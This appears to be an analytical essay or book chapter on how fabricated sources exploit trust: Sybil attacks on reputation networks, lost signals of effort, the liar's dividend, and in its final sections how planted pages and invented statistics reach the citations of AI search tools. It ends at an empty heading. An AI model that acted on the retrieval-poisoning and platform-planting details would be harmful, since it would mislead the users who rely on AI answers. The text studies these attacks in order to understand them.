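In some fields, laypeople have no track records to check. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, defines a cognitive island as a field where people without expertise have no test for telling good work from bad, and which has no links to another field that does have such a test. Aeronautical engineering isn't an island, because anyone can see that planes rarely crash. Particle physics has no test of its own that laypeople can use, but it isn't an island either, because nuclear engineers rely on it and laypeople can see that their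 reactors work. Nguyen thinks that morality and the appreciation of art are probably islands. He suggests the term "cognitive swamp" for fields that are close to being islands, such as high finance before the mortgage crash.

On what Nguyen calls a cognitive island, only someone with some expertise can recognise an expert. Nguyen argues that experts are still useful there, because most people who want moral or musical advice are not complete beginners. They may have a friend who usually reaches the same conclusions more quickly, or who points out things in a painting that they can then see for themselves. But people rely on their own abilities to choose experts, so those with sound judgement will choose good advisers and improve, while those whose judgement is badly wrong will choose bad ones, who confirm their errors and make them more confident. Nguyen calls this second outcome a runaway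 echo chamber, and it can form even if nobody is lazy or malicious.

Hearers who judge sources by how well they fit what they already believe, like those in the simulations based on Olsson's model, make the same kind of mistake. On the mainland, a failed repair or a wet harvest can eventually correct them, but islands have no such checks. People there who start with different views won't agree on who the experts are, so they can't use experts to settle their disputes.

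Easy fabrication makes this worse, although Nguyen doesn't discuss it. Someone with unusual moral views once had to find real people who shared them. An operator can now supply him with a school of invented thinkers who share those views, explain them better than he can, and occasionally correct him on a small point. Nguyen's honest learner recognises someone wiser than himself by these same signs.

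## Judging sources by who vouches for them

Once Goldman's layperson has found a few good experts, she can extend her trust to the people they recommend. Most of us find a builder or a dentist this way. A trust network does this on a larger scale by recording who vouches for whom, so that a program can compute how far to trust a stranger. An operator can invent people to vouch as easily as it invents witnesses, so the result depends heavily on whom the program trusts at the start.

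### How trust passes through a network

PageRank, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed for Google in the late 1990s, treats a link from one web page to another as an endorsement. A page scores highly if high-scoring pages link to it. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) applied the same idea to file-sharing networks, where malicious users answered almost any request with a fake file.

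In EigenTrust, user $i$ keeps a tally $s_{ij}$ of good downloads from user $j$ minus bad ones. The program turns the tallies into shares:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_j \max(s_{ij},0)}.$$

Each user therefore has one unit of trust to hand out, and nobody gains influence by praising a friend a thousand times. One drawback is that a user who sent ten bad files looks the same as a stranger, since both get zero. The program then computes everyone's score $t_j$ by repeating one step until the scores settle:

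$$t_j \leftarrow (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i + a\,p_j.$$

Here $p$ is the starting distribution of trust and $a$ is the fraction that returns to it at each step. A user's score is the share of time someone would spend with that user while following vouches from user to user, with a chance $a$ at each step of jumping back to a starting point.

Among five honest people on the joint-pain forum, Ada vouches for Ben and Carla, Ben for Carla, Carla for Ada, Dev for Carla, and Emil for Dev. If $a$ is 0.2 and trust starts equally with everyone, as in basic PageRank, Carla gets the most trust, 37%, because three people vouch for her. Ada is close behind with only one vouch, because it comes from Carla.

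| | Equal start | Equal start, five fakes added | Ada as seed, with or without the fakes | Ada as seed, and Carla vouches for a fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 34% | 17% | 47% | 28% |
| Ben | 18% | 9% | 19% | 11% |
| Carla | 37% | 19% | 34% | 20% |
| Dev | 7% | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Emil | 4% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| All fakes together | – | 50% | 0 | 40% |

Now the seller adds five fakes, each of whom vouches for the next in a ring. No real person vouches for any of them, yet they hold half of the trust because half the starting points are fake. Each fake scores 10%, more than Ben. If four of them instead vouch for the fifth, and the fifth vouches for those four, the fifth scores 23% and becomes the most trusted member of the forum. With 95 fakes, the seller would hold 95% of the trust.

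Kamvar and colleagues prevent this by starting from a few seeds, which are users there is independent reason to trust, such as the network's designers. If Ada is the only seed, the fakes score zero, however many there are. But Dev and Emil, who are honest, also score zero, because no chain of vouches leads from Ada to them.

In the last column, Carla mistakenly divides her vouch between Ada and one of the fakes, and the ring ends up with 40% of the trust. About 8% flows in at each step. Since the fakes vouch only for one another, trust leaves the ring only when the wanderer jumps back to Ada, so it builds up to five times the inflow. More fakes would not raise the 40%, but an accomplice does help a single fake. Carla's fake scores 12% if it vouches for nobody, because the program then returns its trust to Ada. If it exchanges vouches with a second fake, it scores 22%, more than Carla herself.

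In simulations, Kamvar and colleagues found that EigenTrust greatly reduced bad downloads even when up to 70% of users belonged to a malicious group. They warn that the method fails if a seed joins such a group, and they don't settle how best to choose seeds. They also assume that people who share good files will be good judges of others, but Carla's mistake shows that these are separate skills.

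### Why a network needs a seed

Computer scientists call this kind of manipulation a Sybil attack, after a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. *The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur, introduced the term and argued that without a central authority to certify identities, one party can nearly always pose as many. Participants can test each other with tasks that use up a resource, such as puzzles that keep a computer busy for a minute, but a party with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as a thousand people. Everyone must also take the test at the same moment, since otherwise one computer can take it for any number of identities in turn. Vouching does not solve the problem, because if a network admits anyone for whom three members vouch, a party that controls three members can admit as many others as it likes.

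Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved a related result in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005). If a score treats all nodes alike and depends only on the pattern of vouches, it cannot resist Sybil identities unless it is trivial, such as one that is the same for everyone. On the forum, the seller can create a fake Ada who vouches for a fake Ben and a fake Carla, and go on until the fakes reproduce the whole pattern. The real and fake Carla then have identical places in the pattern, so they must get the same score. Copying a community of a million people this way used to be impractical because somebody had to write what the copies said.

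Cheng and Friedman also showed that measures computed outward from a seed, such as maximum flow, can resist the attack. Suppose each vouch can carry one unit of trust, and a person's score is the most trust that can flow to them from the seed. If the seller has 10,000 fakes and honest people have vouched for them three times in total, all trust that reaches a fake must pass through those three vouches. No fake can therefore score more than three, however often the fakes vouch for each other.

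If the program scores people one at a time, each of the 10,000 fakes could have a score of three. To limit the whole group to three units, the program has to send trust to everyone in a single flow, so that any trust one fake receives is unavailable to the others. Raph Levien used this approach for Advogato, a website for free-software developers, where the number of fakes that could get in depended on how many mistakes honest members made.

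### How many fakes get through

*SybilLimit* (2008), by Haifeng Yu and colleagues, treats friendships in large social networks as vouches and guarantees a limit on the number of fakes accepted. For each friendship between a real person and a fake, that number is at most proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of honest people. In a simulated network of a million people, this came to about ten fakes per such friendship, compared with about 2,000 for an earlier protocol by some of the same researchers.

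When Ada decides whether a stranger is real, both of them take many short random walks along friendships and compare the last friendship each walk crossed. Two honest people in a well-connected network will almost certainly share at least one of these last friendships, for the same reason that a party of a few dozen guests usually includes two with the same birthday. A fake's walks can enter the honest part of the network only through its friendships there. Ada also limits how many strangers she accepts based on any one match.

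The guarantee holds only if friendships between real people and fakes are rare. If the protocol may admit ten fakes for each such friendship, and 100,000 of a million real people each befriend one fake, it may admit a million fakes, as many as there are people. Zhi Yang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) by examining more than 600,000 fake accounts on the Chinese social network Renren. The fakes befriended ordinary users, and very few had links to one another. A method that looks for tight clusters of fakes connected to real users by a few friendships would have missed most of them.

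The honest region must also be well connected, so that short walks can reach any part of it. Yu and colleagues found that three real networks met this condition. But Abedelaziz Mohaisen and colleagues found in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (2010) that walks had to be much longer than designers had assumed. An honest group with few outside friends, such as a village that has just come online, can look much like a cluster of fakes.

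### Who pays for cheap names

Dev and Emil lose out because the program cannot distinguish an honest stranger from a fake. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick explained in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) why communities treat newcomers badly even when most of them are honest.

Suppose members of a community trade with one another. Two who deal honestly gain 1 each, and two who cheat gain nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If the community treated newcomers the same as veterans, a member could cheat, collect 2 instead of 1, and come back under a new name. The community can prevent this by making a new name worth less than an old one. For example, veterans may cheat newcomers on their first deal, and newcomers who put up with it become veterans. Someone who cheats and returns then gains 2 on the first deal and loses 1 on the next, for a total of 1,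 while a veteran who deals honestly with other veterans both times gains 2.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement can do substantially better as long as names are free. The deterrent works, but each newcomer's first deal produces a total gain of 1 instead of 2. Honest newcomers bear this loss, while veterans gain from the arrangement. An operator with a thousand fake identities also loses on each one's first deal, but it can treat the dues as a routine business expense.

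Friedman and Resnick suggested charging an entry fee, which would keep out poor people as well as cheats. Alternatively, they suggested that a trusted issuer give each person one name that they cannot replace, an early version of what people now call personhood credentials.

### How honest people come to vouch for fakes

All these guarantees depend on honest people rarely vouching for fakes. In March 2026 a marketing researcher, Metehan Yesilyurt, set up a website that shows how easily they can. He had a language model write invented statistics on marketing, online shopping and web technology for 200 countries. In *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (2026), Yesilyurt says this took under half an hour, though his later account mentions 50,000 statistics and a full day. A notice on the homepage explained the experiment to people using a browser, but he had encoded it so that automated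 crawlers would miss it.

Seven months later, Yesilyurt (2026) reported in *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* that his numbers had appeared in an investment research note from Qatar's largest financial group, an academic article, an Indian business publication and a report by a Canadian community of influencers. More than 330 sites linked to his, including those of Shopify, DHL and the hosting company Bluehost.

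Yesilyurt works for Peec AI, a vendor that helps companies appear in AI tools' answers, so he has an interest in showing that such tactics work. KIberblick's *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (2026) points out that his article for the company ends with advice on presenting real statistics to language models, that he does not identify the academic article, and that outsiders cannot check his measurements. But the link count is the easiest of his figures to test, because it comes from two commercial databases that others can search.

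If the count is right, trust networks have a serious problem. A site that had no links in March had over 330 by October, some of them from companies to which many others link. In a maximum-flow calculation, the limit on the trust it could receive would have risen from zero to over 330 units, without any fake accomplices. The people who added the links probably didn't mean to vouch for anything. An EigenTrust user vouches for someone after downloading a file from them and finding that it works, but a writer who links to a statistic may only have needed a number.

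Each citation also makes the next one more likely. A writer who finds the figure in a bank's research note has a better reason to repeat it than one who finds it on an unknown website, and Yesilyurt calls this process citation laundering. KIberblick reports that he holds ChatGPT mainly responsible for first bringing the figures to writers' attention. Google's search engine did better, because although it indexed nearly all the pages within a week, two updates soon afterwards made them almost invisible in its results. Google now considers much more than links, so its success is little evidence that vouching works on its own.

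Operators of political campaigns look for the same kind of help. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, a report from October 2026, describes two campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. One, a Russian campaign, ran a front research centre in Latin America. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Social Research Center presented itself as a platform for studying the Indian diaspora and India's relations with the region. Its operators appeared to control it through an invented identity. They recruited local people who, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know whom they were working for and did their research in good faith.

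Most of the centre's publications seem to have been genuine work by these employees. A reader who judged the centre by its output, or telephoned one of its researchers, would have found nothing wrong. The employees had in effect vouched for their employer with their own names and careers, which the operators could not have fabricated. In August, OpenAI had already reported another Russian campaign in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). That campaign promoted the International Burke Institute, which called itself an "expert community" based in Israel. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, calls it a fake think tank and says it published its own index of countries' "sovereignty".

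The other October campaign came from Iran and used seven fake journalists. They pitched articles on the conflict between Iran and the United States to editors, and Antoniuk reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also posted batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that the Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 articles by four of the fake journalists and has since removed their author pages.

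Another of the seven posted on the American site Daily Kos, in a section where anyone can publish without staff review. Daily Kos had not vouched for the author, but a reader who arrived from a link could easily have thought it had, and a program that counts links would make the same mistake.

NPR also describes a hoax in Peru that passed through several honest people. In reports to their superiors, the Russian operators said they had impersonated an education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event, a Polish outlet took up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring Bandera's admirers from entering the country. The operators also claimed credit for things they had not done, so their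 own reports are weak evidence. But if this one is accurate, the journalists truthfully reported a real event, and the only fabricated source was the supposed education authority that had asked for it.

It is less clear how much AI contributed. OpenAI thought both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier, and the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their bosses. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that the Iranian operators gained more from it, because it gave them prose good enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thinks they would have struggled to write that well a few years ago.

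### Propagandists who need no fakes

A propagandist can also mislead people who trust only honest sources. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020), James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner studied how this happens, using computer models inspired by the tobacco industry's campaign to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. In their models, scientists run trials comparing an established treatment with a new one that is slightly better. They share the results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers, who run no trials, hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist who wants them to prefer the established treatment.

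The propagandist can run many small trials and publish only those that favour the old treatment. In another method, which Weatherall and colleagues call selective sharing, the propagandist does no research but collects the independent scientists' results and passes on only those in which the new treatment happened to do badly. Every result is genuine, and the scientists who produced it are competent and honest. Even so, the policymakers can become convinced that the old treatment is better while the scientists reach the right answer.

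For example, suppose the old treatment is known to work half the time and the new one works 55% of the time. The policymaker is deciding whether the new one's rate is 55% or 45%. A hundred scientists each test it on ten patients, and in about 26 of the trials fewer than half the patients recover. The propagandist passes on only those trials. If the policymaker follows 20 of the scientists directly and hears about the other 80 only through the propagandist, she will see, on average, 43 more failures than successes. Each extra failure multiplies the odds against the new treatment by 0.55/0.45, so she ends up about 5,600 to 1 against the better treatment.

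If one team had tested the treatment on all 1,000 patients, the chance of a result below half would have been less than one in a thousand, and the propagandist would almost certainly have had nothing to pass on. Weatherall and colleagues found that propaganda works best when studies are small. A larger scientific community can make propaganda more effective, because it produces more misleading results for the propagandist to choose from. Policymakers did better when they listened to more of the scientists directly.

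## Lost signals of honesty and general distrust

A reader who finds neither a track record for a source nor anyone she trusts to vouch for it can still look for signs of effort, such as careful prose, precise detail or a list of references. Economists have a theory of why such effort can be evidence of reliability and when it stops being so.

### Why costly signs work

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence published a model of job applicants whose ability employers cannot see. Studying is easier for able people in the model, so employers can treat a degree as a sign of ability as long as getting one is worth the trouble for able people but not for everyone else. This holds even if the courses taught nothing useful.

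A physiotherapist who has treated hundreds of knees might write a detailed page on knee exercises in an hour, while an impostor would need three days of reading. If the trust the page earns is worth a day's work to either of them, only the physiotherapist has reason to write it. If 80% of physiotherapists and 5% of impostors have such a page, having one multiplies the odds that the author is genuine by 16. Once a language model can write the page in a minute for anyone, perhaps 95% of physiotherapists and 90% of impostors will have one, and that factor falls to about 1.1.

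The page is then little better evidence than the statement "I am a physiotherapist". Economists call a statement cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to make and nobody can check it. Cheap talk can still inform people when speaker and hearer want the same thing. For example, a friend who says which café she is waiting in has no reason to lie. A seller does have a reason, so his customers need a sign that is harder for a dishonest seller to produce than for an honest one.

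### Cover letters before and after language models

The best evidence that language models have destroyed such a sign comes from a job market. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, a site where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and 2.7 million applications. Employers there need some quick way to sort applicants, since they may receive around 60 applications within minutes, as Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

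Galdin and Silbert had a language model score how well each letter fitted its job. It scored nine criteria from 0 to 2, and five of these, such as whether the applicant had understood the task, counted double. A letter nearly identical to another by the same applicant scored zero on those five. The site's click data also showed how long each applicant took to apply after opening the job post, which employers cannot see.

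Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a cover letter one standard deviation better than another improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as asking for about $26 less. Employers had good reason to value better letters, because applicants who spent longer wrote better-fitting ones and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. This signal depended on very little effort, as applicants took about a minute and a half on average.

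In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes the letter with one click. Its letters scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters from before ChatGPT, and applicants who spent longer on a letter written with the tool tended to get lower scores. By the spring of 2024, a letter one standard deviation better was worth only about $15. Scores varied more than before, but they no longer predicted whether the applicant would do the job well. Time spent on the letter still did, but employers could no longer judge it from the letter, which had been their only way to do so.

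Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on hiring by building a model of the market before ChatGPT and removing the letters from it. Employers in the model hired applicants from the most able fifth 19% less often and those from the least able fifth 14% more often. Without letters, applicants could compete only on price, and able applicants tended to ask for more. Wages fell by 5%. Employers lost almost nothing, because lower wages made up for weaker workers, so the main losers were able applicants, who could no longer show their ability.

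These hiring figures come from a simulation in which letters carry no information, whereas real employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. In the actual data, the job completion rate was 99% of its earlier level. Employers may have chosen worse workers without getting worse results because AI also helped those workers write code. Galdin and Silbert did observe the fall in the value of letters directly.

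Other studies of the same question mostly agree. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also used data from Freelancer.com. They found that access to the letter-writing tool led to more callbacks from employers and that weak writers' letters improved most, which would blur the difference between weak and strong applicants. According to *Labor market signals* (2026), language models make cover letters less informative, and recruiters who learn that applicants use these models place more value on good letters written by people. That helps skilled writers only if recruiters can identify those letters.

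Bo Cowgill argues in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI's effect on how well writing signals skill depends on the conditions, and that AI sometimes makes differences in skill clearer. This could happen if the people who know a subject best also get the most out of the tools. A physiotherapist might spot bad advice about knees in a chatbot's draft and remove it, but a reader has to know something about knees to notice the difference.

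### Which signs lose their value

Good writing alone was a weak signal even before language models. Galdin and Silbert also scored letters for clear English, a professional tone and mentions of relevant skills, and found that employers put no measurable value on these. An applicant could polish one letter and send it to a hundred employers, so polish was weak evidence of effort on any one job. A handsome website is also weak evidence, since a fabricator can buy one template and reuse it.

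Specific detail used to be better evidence of honesty, because the writer had to come up with new details for each account. Language models have weakened this signal most. A seller can now ask for fifty accounts of recovery, each with its own job, injury and timetable. Metehan Yesilyurt produced 60,000 pages of invented statistics for about $10.

References are still useful because readers can check them. A long list of references is now weak evidence of effort, since a model can produce one for any claim. But a reader who opens a reference and finds that it supports the claim has evidence that doesn't depend on who wrote the page or how much effort it took. Readers now have to do this checking themselves, whereas the author's effort used to spare them the work.

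Making writing easier can also improve communication. Galdin and Silbert point out that language models, which do harm when senders want to persuade, can help when senders only want to inform. For example, a clinic that uses a chatbot to state its opening hours more clearly informs its patients better.

### Careful sources in a market for lemons

If readers cannot tell careful work from fabrication, they have no reason to pay more for careful work. George Akerlof described the consequences in 1970 using second-hand cars. A buyer who cannot tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") will offer only the price of an average car. Owners of good cars find this too low and keep their cars, so the average car on sale gets worse and the price falls further. In the extreme case, nobody sells a good car, even though many buyers would pay what it is worth.

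Suppose that a careful report on a supplement is worth 10 to a reader and costs 6 to produce, while a fabricated one is worth nothing and costs almost nothing. A reader who cannot tell them apart will pay $10(1-f)$, where $f$ is the fabricated share. If 30% of reports are fabricated, she pays 7 and careful authors make a profit, but if half are, she pays 5 and careful authors lose money on every report. As they leave, the fabricated share rises and the price drops further, while fabricators can stay at almost any price. Careful authors start to leave once the fabricated share passes 40%, when most reports are still careful.

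The argument assumes that careful authors depend on readers for money or attention. A university scientist who writes about supplements does not, and neither does a hobbyist. It also assumes that readers judge every report by the average reliability of all reports. Akerlof noted that brand names and guarantees can prevent the collapse, because they let buyers tell sellers apart. Newspapers have brand names, so readers who become aware of fakes may turn to the newspapers they know, or they may turn away from all news.

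### A newspaper that gained from distrust

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, ran an experiment with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German daily. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, nearly all of them subscribers, took one of two randomly assigned quizzes. In one, they saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which pictures AI had made. In the other, they saw real pictures and had to say which countries they came from. Each quiz took about four minutes. People got 28% of the answers right in the AI quiz and 88% in the other.

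The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It also lowered trust in every outlet on the list, from the *Süddeutsche* and public television to TikTok, though only by about 0.05 standard deviations each. On a scale with a maximum of 3, average trust in the *Süddeutsche* fell by 0.02 from 2.91.

Yet the people who had taken the AI quiz read the newspaper more. Their daily visits rose by about 2.5% relative to the other group over the first three days, but the difference then faded and was not statistically significant after the first five days. After five months, they were about a third less likely to have cancelled their subscriptions, a difference of just over one subscriber in a hundred. Campante and colleagues estimate that keeping those subscribers would bring the newspaper €456,000 a year.

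They explain this with a model in which readers want accurate reports and fakes make every outlet less accurate. A newspaper that can check pictures loses less accuracy than its rivals. Readers' trust in it falls a little, but their trust in its rivals falls much more, so readers rely on it more.

This is good evidence that awareness of fakes need not ruin careful journalism, but it comes from a favourable case. Participants' trust in the newspaper was already near the top of the scale, and one of the researchers works there. The quiz did not change how much people said they would pay for news. A survey in February 2026, with a different and much smaller sample, found that the quiz had no effect on concern or trust.

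The newspaper also escapes the lemons problem because its readers can find it by name. The extra visits came from people who went to the site themselves, none through social media. A careful but unknown blogger cannot benefit this way, because readers who doubt unknown sources will doubt her too. Fakes may therefore move readers towards established names without making careful work by newcomers any more profitable. Deposits and publishing fees are one attempt to give careful newcomers a costly signal of honesty again.

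### Three kinds of harm from fake people

The careful blogger loses readers even though she has done nothing wrong. In *Liars and Trolls and Bots Online*, Harris (2023) discusses this as one of the harms caused by "fake persons", his term for trolls and bots with invented human identities. Like other fakes, they can cause false beliefs, misplaced doubt or a loss of warrant.

The false beliefs are often about people. Like sock puppets, thousands of bots can make a made-up story look widely accepted. Even accurate posts can mislead if bots share them so often that a rare opinion seems popular. Harris also imagines Tim, who meets bots online every day without ever having heard of them, and reasonably concludes that people are foolish and dishonest. Some fabricators want this effect, such as the white supremacists who posed as Black Twitter users to discredit them.

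Someone who knows about bots can mistake real people for fakes. This is especially tempting when a popular story goes against her politics, since she can then dismiss both the story and the people who shared it. Harris adds that warnings about fakes can make this worse. A study of Russian trolls on Twitter during the 2016 American election found that they reached few people besides strong partisans, while news reports about the trolls reached an enormous audience.

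Fake testimony can remove the warrant for a belief even if nobody makes a mistake. A reader who believes a real person's comment among hundreds of fake ones is like the driver in the fake-barn thought experiment, who happens to look at a real barn among painted barn fronts.

Harris argues that it is hard to resist all three at once. Suppose a hundred posters on the joint-pain forum report that the supplement worked, and half of them are invented. A reader who trusts them all believes fifty invented people, and a reader who trusts none dismisses fifty honest ones. If she gives each poster an even chance of being real, she avoids both errors but doesn't know whether any particular poster exists. Being more or less suspicious only moves her between these outcomes, so she can do better only by finding a way to tell the posters apart.

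Harris rejects two simple solutions. Ignoring online evidence altogether would silence people who have no other platform, and people cannot simply choose not to be influenced by what they see. Learning to spot fakes would not be enough, because nobody can inspect the tens of thousands of accounts that liked a post. He thinks it more promising for technology to show readers how much of a post's spread is due to fake accounts.

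### The liar's dividend

General doubt helps anyone who wants to deny something true, a benefit the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, looked for it in five experiments between 2021 and 2022 with a total of 15,287 American adults. Participants read or watched a real story about an insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four politicians, two from each party. They then saw a response attributed to the politician but written by the researchers.

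In four of the experiments, the politician either said nothing or falsely called the story misinformation. One version of this claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. When the story was in text, the first version raised support by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and the second raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of participants opposed the politician after silence, compared with 32% to 34% after a claim of misinformation. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile.

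Two experiments tested both versions of the claim against video, and support for the politician rose significantly in only one of the four tests. In that test, run in November 2022 just after an election, the version that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. These mostly null results fit the idea that people accept an accusation of fakery when they think the evidence is easy to fake. The experiments took place before convincing fake video became easy to make, however, so a politician who calls a real video fake today may well gain more support than these results suggest.

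Politicians who called a story fake did not reduce trust in the media compared with those who stayed silent, whether the story was in text or video. Trust was already low, as only 23% to 33% of participants who saw no such claim said they trusted the media. The claim also had no consistent effect on whether participants believed the story, so some of the gain in support may have come from people who still believed it but liked the politician's defiance. However, in the last experiment, which asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, belief fell from 44% to about 35%.

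It is also unclear how much of the dividend depends on fakes. In the remaining experiment, a claim of misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology, but it did not do significantly better than a plain denial (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, $p = 0.17$). Politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes, and this experiment cannot show whether denials work better now. A denial should hardly change anyone's mind, because an innocent politician would deny the story and a guilty one usually would too. The gains in support therefore suggest that people give such statements more weight than they deserve.

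### When distrust does more harm than gullibility

Warnings about fakes can make people reject true reports as well as false ones, so the value of a warning depends on how many false reports people encounter. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, simulated this with a score that rises when people accept reliable information and falls when they accept misinformation. They found that persuading people to accept more reliable news improves the score far more than persuading them to reject false news. This held even when believing falsehoods also made people trust reliable news less.

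The result depends on their assumption that misinformation is rare. Write $m$ for the share of reports that are false, $a$ for the share of true reports that people accept and $b$ for the share of false ones that they accept. The average score per report is then

$$(1-m)\,a - m\,b.$$

Raising $a$ by one percentage point improves the score $(1-m)/m$ times as much as lowering $b$ by one point. If one report in twenty is false, this ratio is 19. In that case, if people accept 70% of true reports and 30% of false ones, teaching them to reject every false report would improve the score only as much as getting them to accept about 72% of the true ones.

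The table applies the formula to higher shares, with scores per hundred reports. Its last column shows the effect of general distrust, which makes people accept fewer reports of both kinds.

| Share of reports that are false | Score | Accept 10 points more of the true reports | Accept 10 points fewer of the false reports | Accept 10 points fewer of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65 | +9.5 | +0.5 | −9 |
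| 20% | 50 | +8 | +2 | −6 |
| 50% | 20 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| 90% | −20 | +1 | +9 | +8 |

The conclusion therefore holds when a moderate share of reports are false, but not when a high share are. When half of all reports are false, accepting more truth and rejecting more falsehood are equally useful. Above half, rejecting falsehood matters more, and even distrusting every report is an improvement. When nine reports in ten are false, people in this example would do better to believe nothing, which would raise their score from −20 to zero.

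The score also treats believing a falsehood as exactly as bad as believing a truth is good. Someone who wrongly believes that a supplement can replace her medicine may suffer much more than she would gain from one true report. If one report in twenty is false, getting better at rejecting falsehoods helps more than getting equally better at accepting truths only if a false belief does more than 19 times as much harm as a true one does good. That is implausible for most news but possible for some medical advice.

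Acerbi and colleagues wrote about people's news as a whole, before language models were widely used. Most of what people read probably still contains far less than 50% falsehood, and Dolezal and colleagues found no sign that the spread of machine-written text up to May 2025 had made websites less accurate. Someone who mainly reads established newspapers would miss a great deal of accurate information by distrusting everything, while someone reading a forum where sellers have written nine posts in ten would miss almost nothing. Warnings about fakes are therefore most useful when they tell people which channels are full of them, since otherwise people may distrust newspapers as well.

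## How fabricated pages reach the answers of AI search tools

When someone asks an AI search tool whether a supplement helps sore knees, the tool chooses the sources for her. It may draw on a medical journal, a shop and a forum post for a single paragraph, and the wording sounds equally confident about all three. The share of fabricated pages among those the tool selects is what matters to her, and it can be much higher or lower than the share on the web as a whole.

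### From question to cited answer

Most AI search tools use a process called retrieval-augmented generation. The tool first rewrites the user's question as one or more search queries. A search engine looks these up in its index, a stored copy of pages that its crawlers have collected, and returns some candidates. A ranking program scores the candidates for relevance, and sometimes for credibility, and passes the best few to a language model, which uses them to write an answer and cites some of them. A fabricated page has to get through every step to reach the answer, but the user sees only the answer and its citations.

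Companies say little about the steps between a page going online and an AI search tool citing it, so researchers mostly infer them from the citations. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from 28 expert question-and-answer communities to ten models from five companies. Of the 761,495 citations they could check, 29% were to blogs and social media, 21% to company pages, 18% to official institutions and 9% to research papers. They judged 27% of the citations to be the wrong type of source for the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question.

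That share was 8% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 30% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku. Models from the same company had similar citation patterns, and differences between companies explained 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality, so the search systems probably matter more than the models. A blog can be honest and correct. But Seo and colleagues failed to download more than a third of the cited pages, mostly because forums blocked them, so these figures probably understate how much the tools rely on forums.

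Blocking crawlers can also change which pages the tools can choose from. A newspaper may ask an AI company not to crawl its site, but someone who plants a page has no reason to. If the tools followed every such request, they would lose only honest pages. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* found that some tools retrieved information from publishers that had blocked them, so the loss is not complete.

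### Popular sites that anyone can write for

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) conducted the most thorough study of how planted pages get into AI search answers, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. In March 2026 they put 120 questions, about half in Chinese and half in English, to ten tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and the Chinese tools Doubao and DeepSeek. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites.

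A few sites received a large share of the citations. Twenty sites supplied 71% of the citations in Wenxin, the tool of the Chinese search company Baidu, but only 21% in DeepSeek. Reddit was the most cited site in Google's tool and in Grok, while YouTube was the most cited in Perplexity. Doubao gave 26% of its citations to sites belonging to its owner, ByteDance, 13.5 times the share that other tools gave those sites.

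Ordinary users can publish on most of the sites that AI search tools cite most, on average eight of each tool's top ten. Liu and colleagues tested 22 such platforms in April 2026 by trying to open three accounts on each and publish harmless articles. Eighteen platforms reviewed posts within minutes or showed no sign of reviewing them. On 15, a newcomer could both open an account and post with little or moderate difficulty. The rest required more of newcomers. For example, Toutiao, a Chinese news platform, required authors to have 1,000 followers, and Reddit required a score that users earn from one another.

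A tool that keeps citing such a platform in effect treats everyone who can post there as a reliable source. The platform's moderators check posts against their own rules and do not control whether an AI tool later presents one as evidence.

### The invented concept

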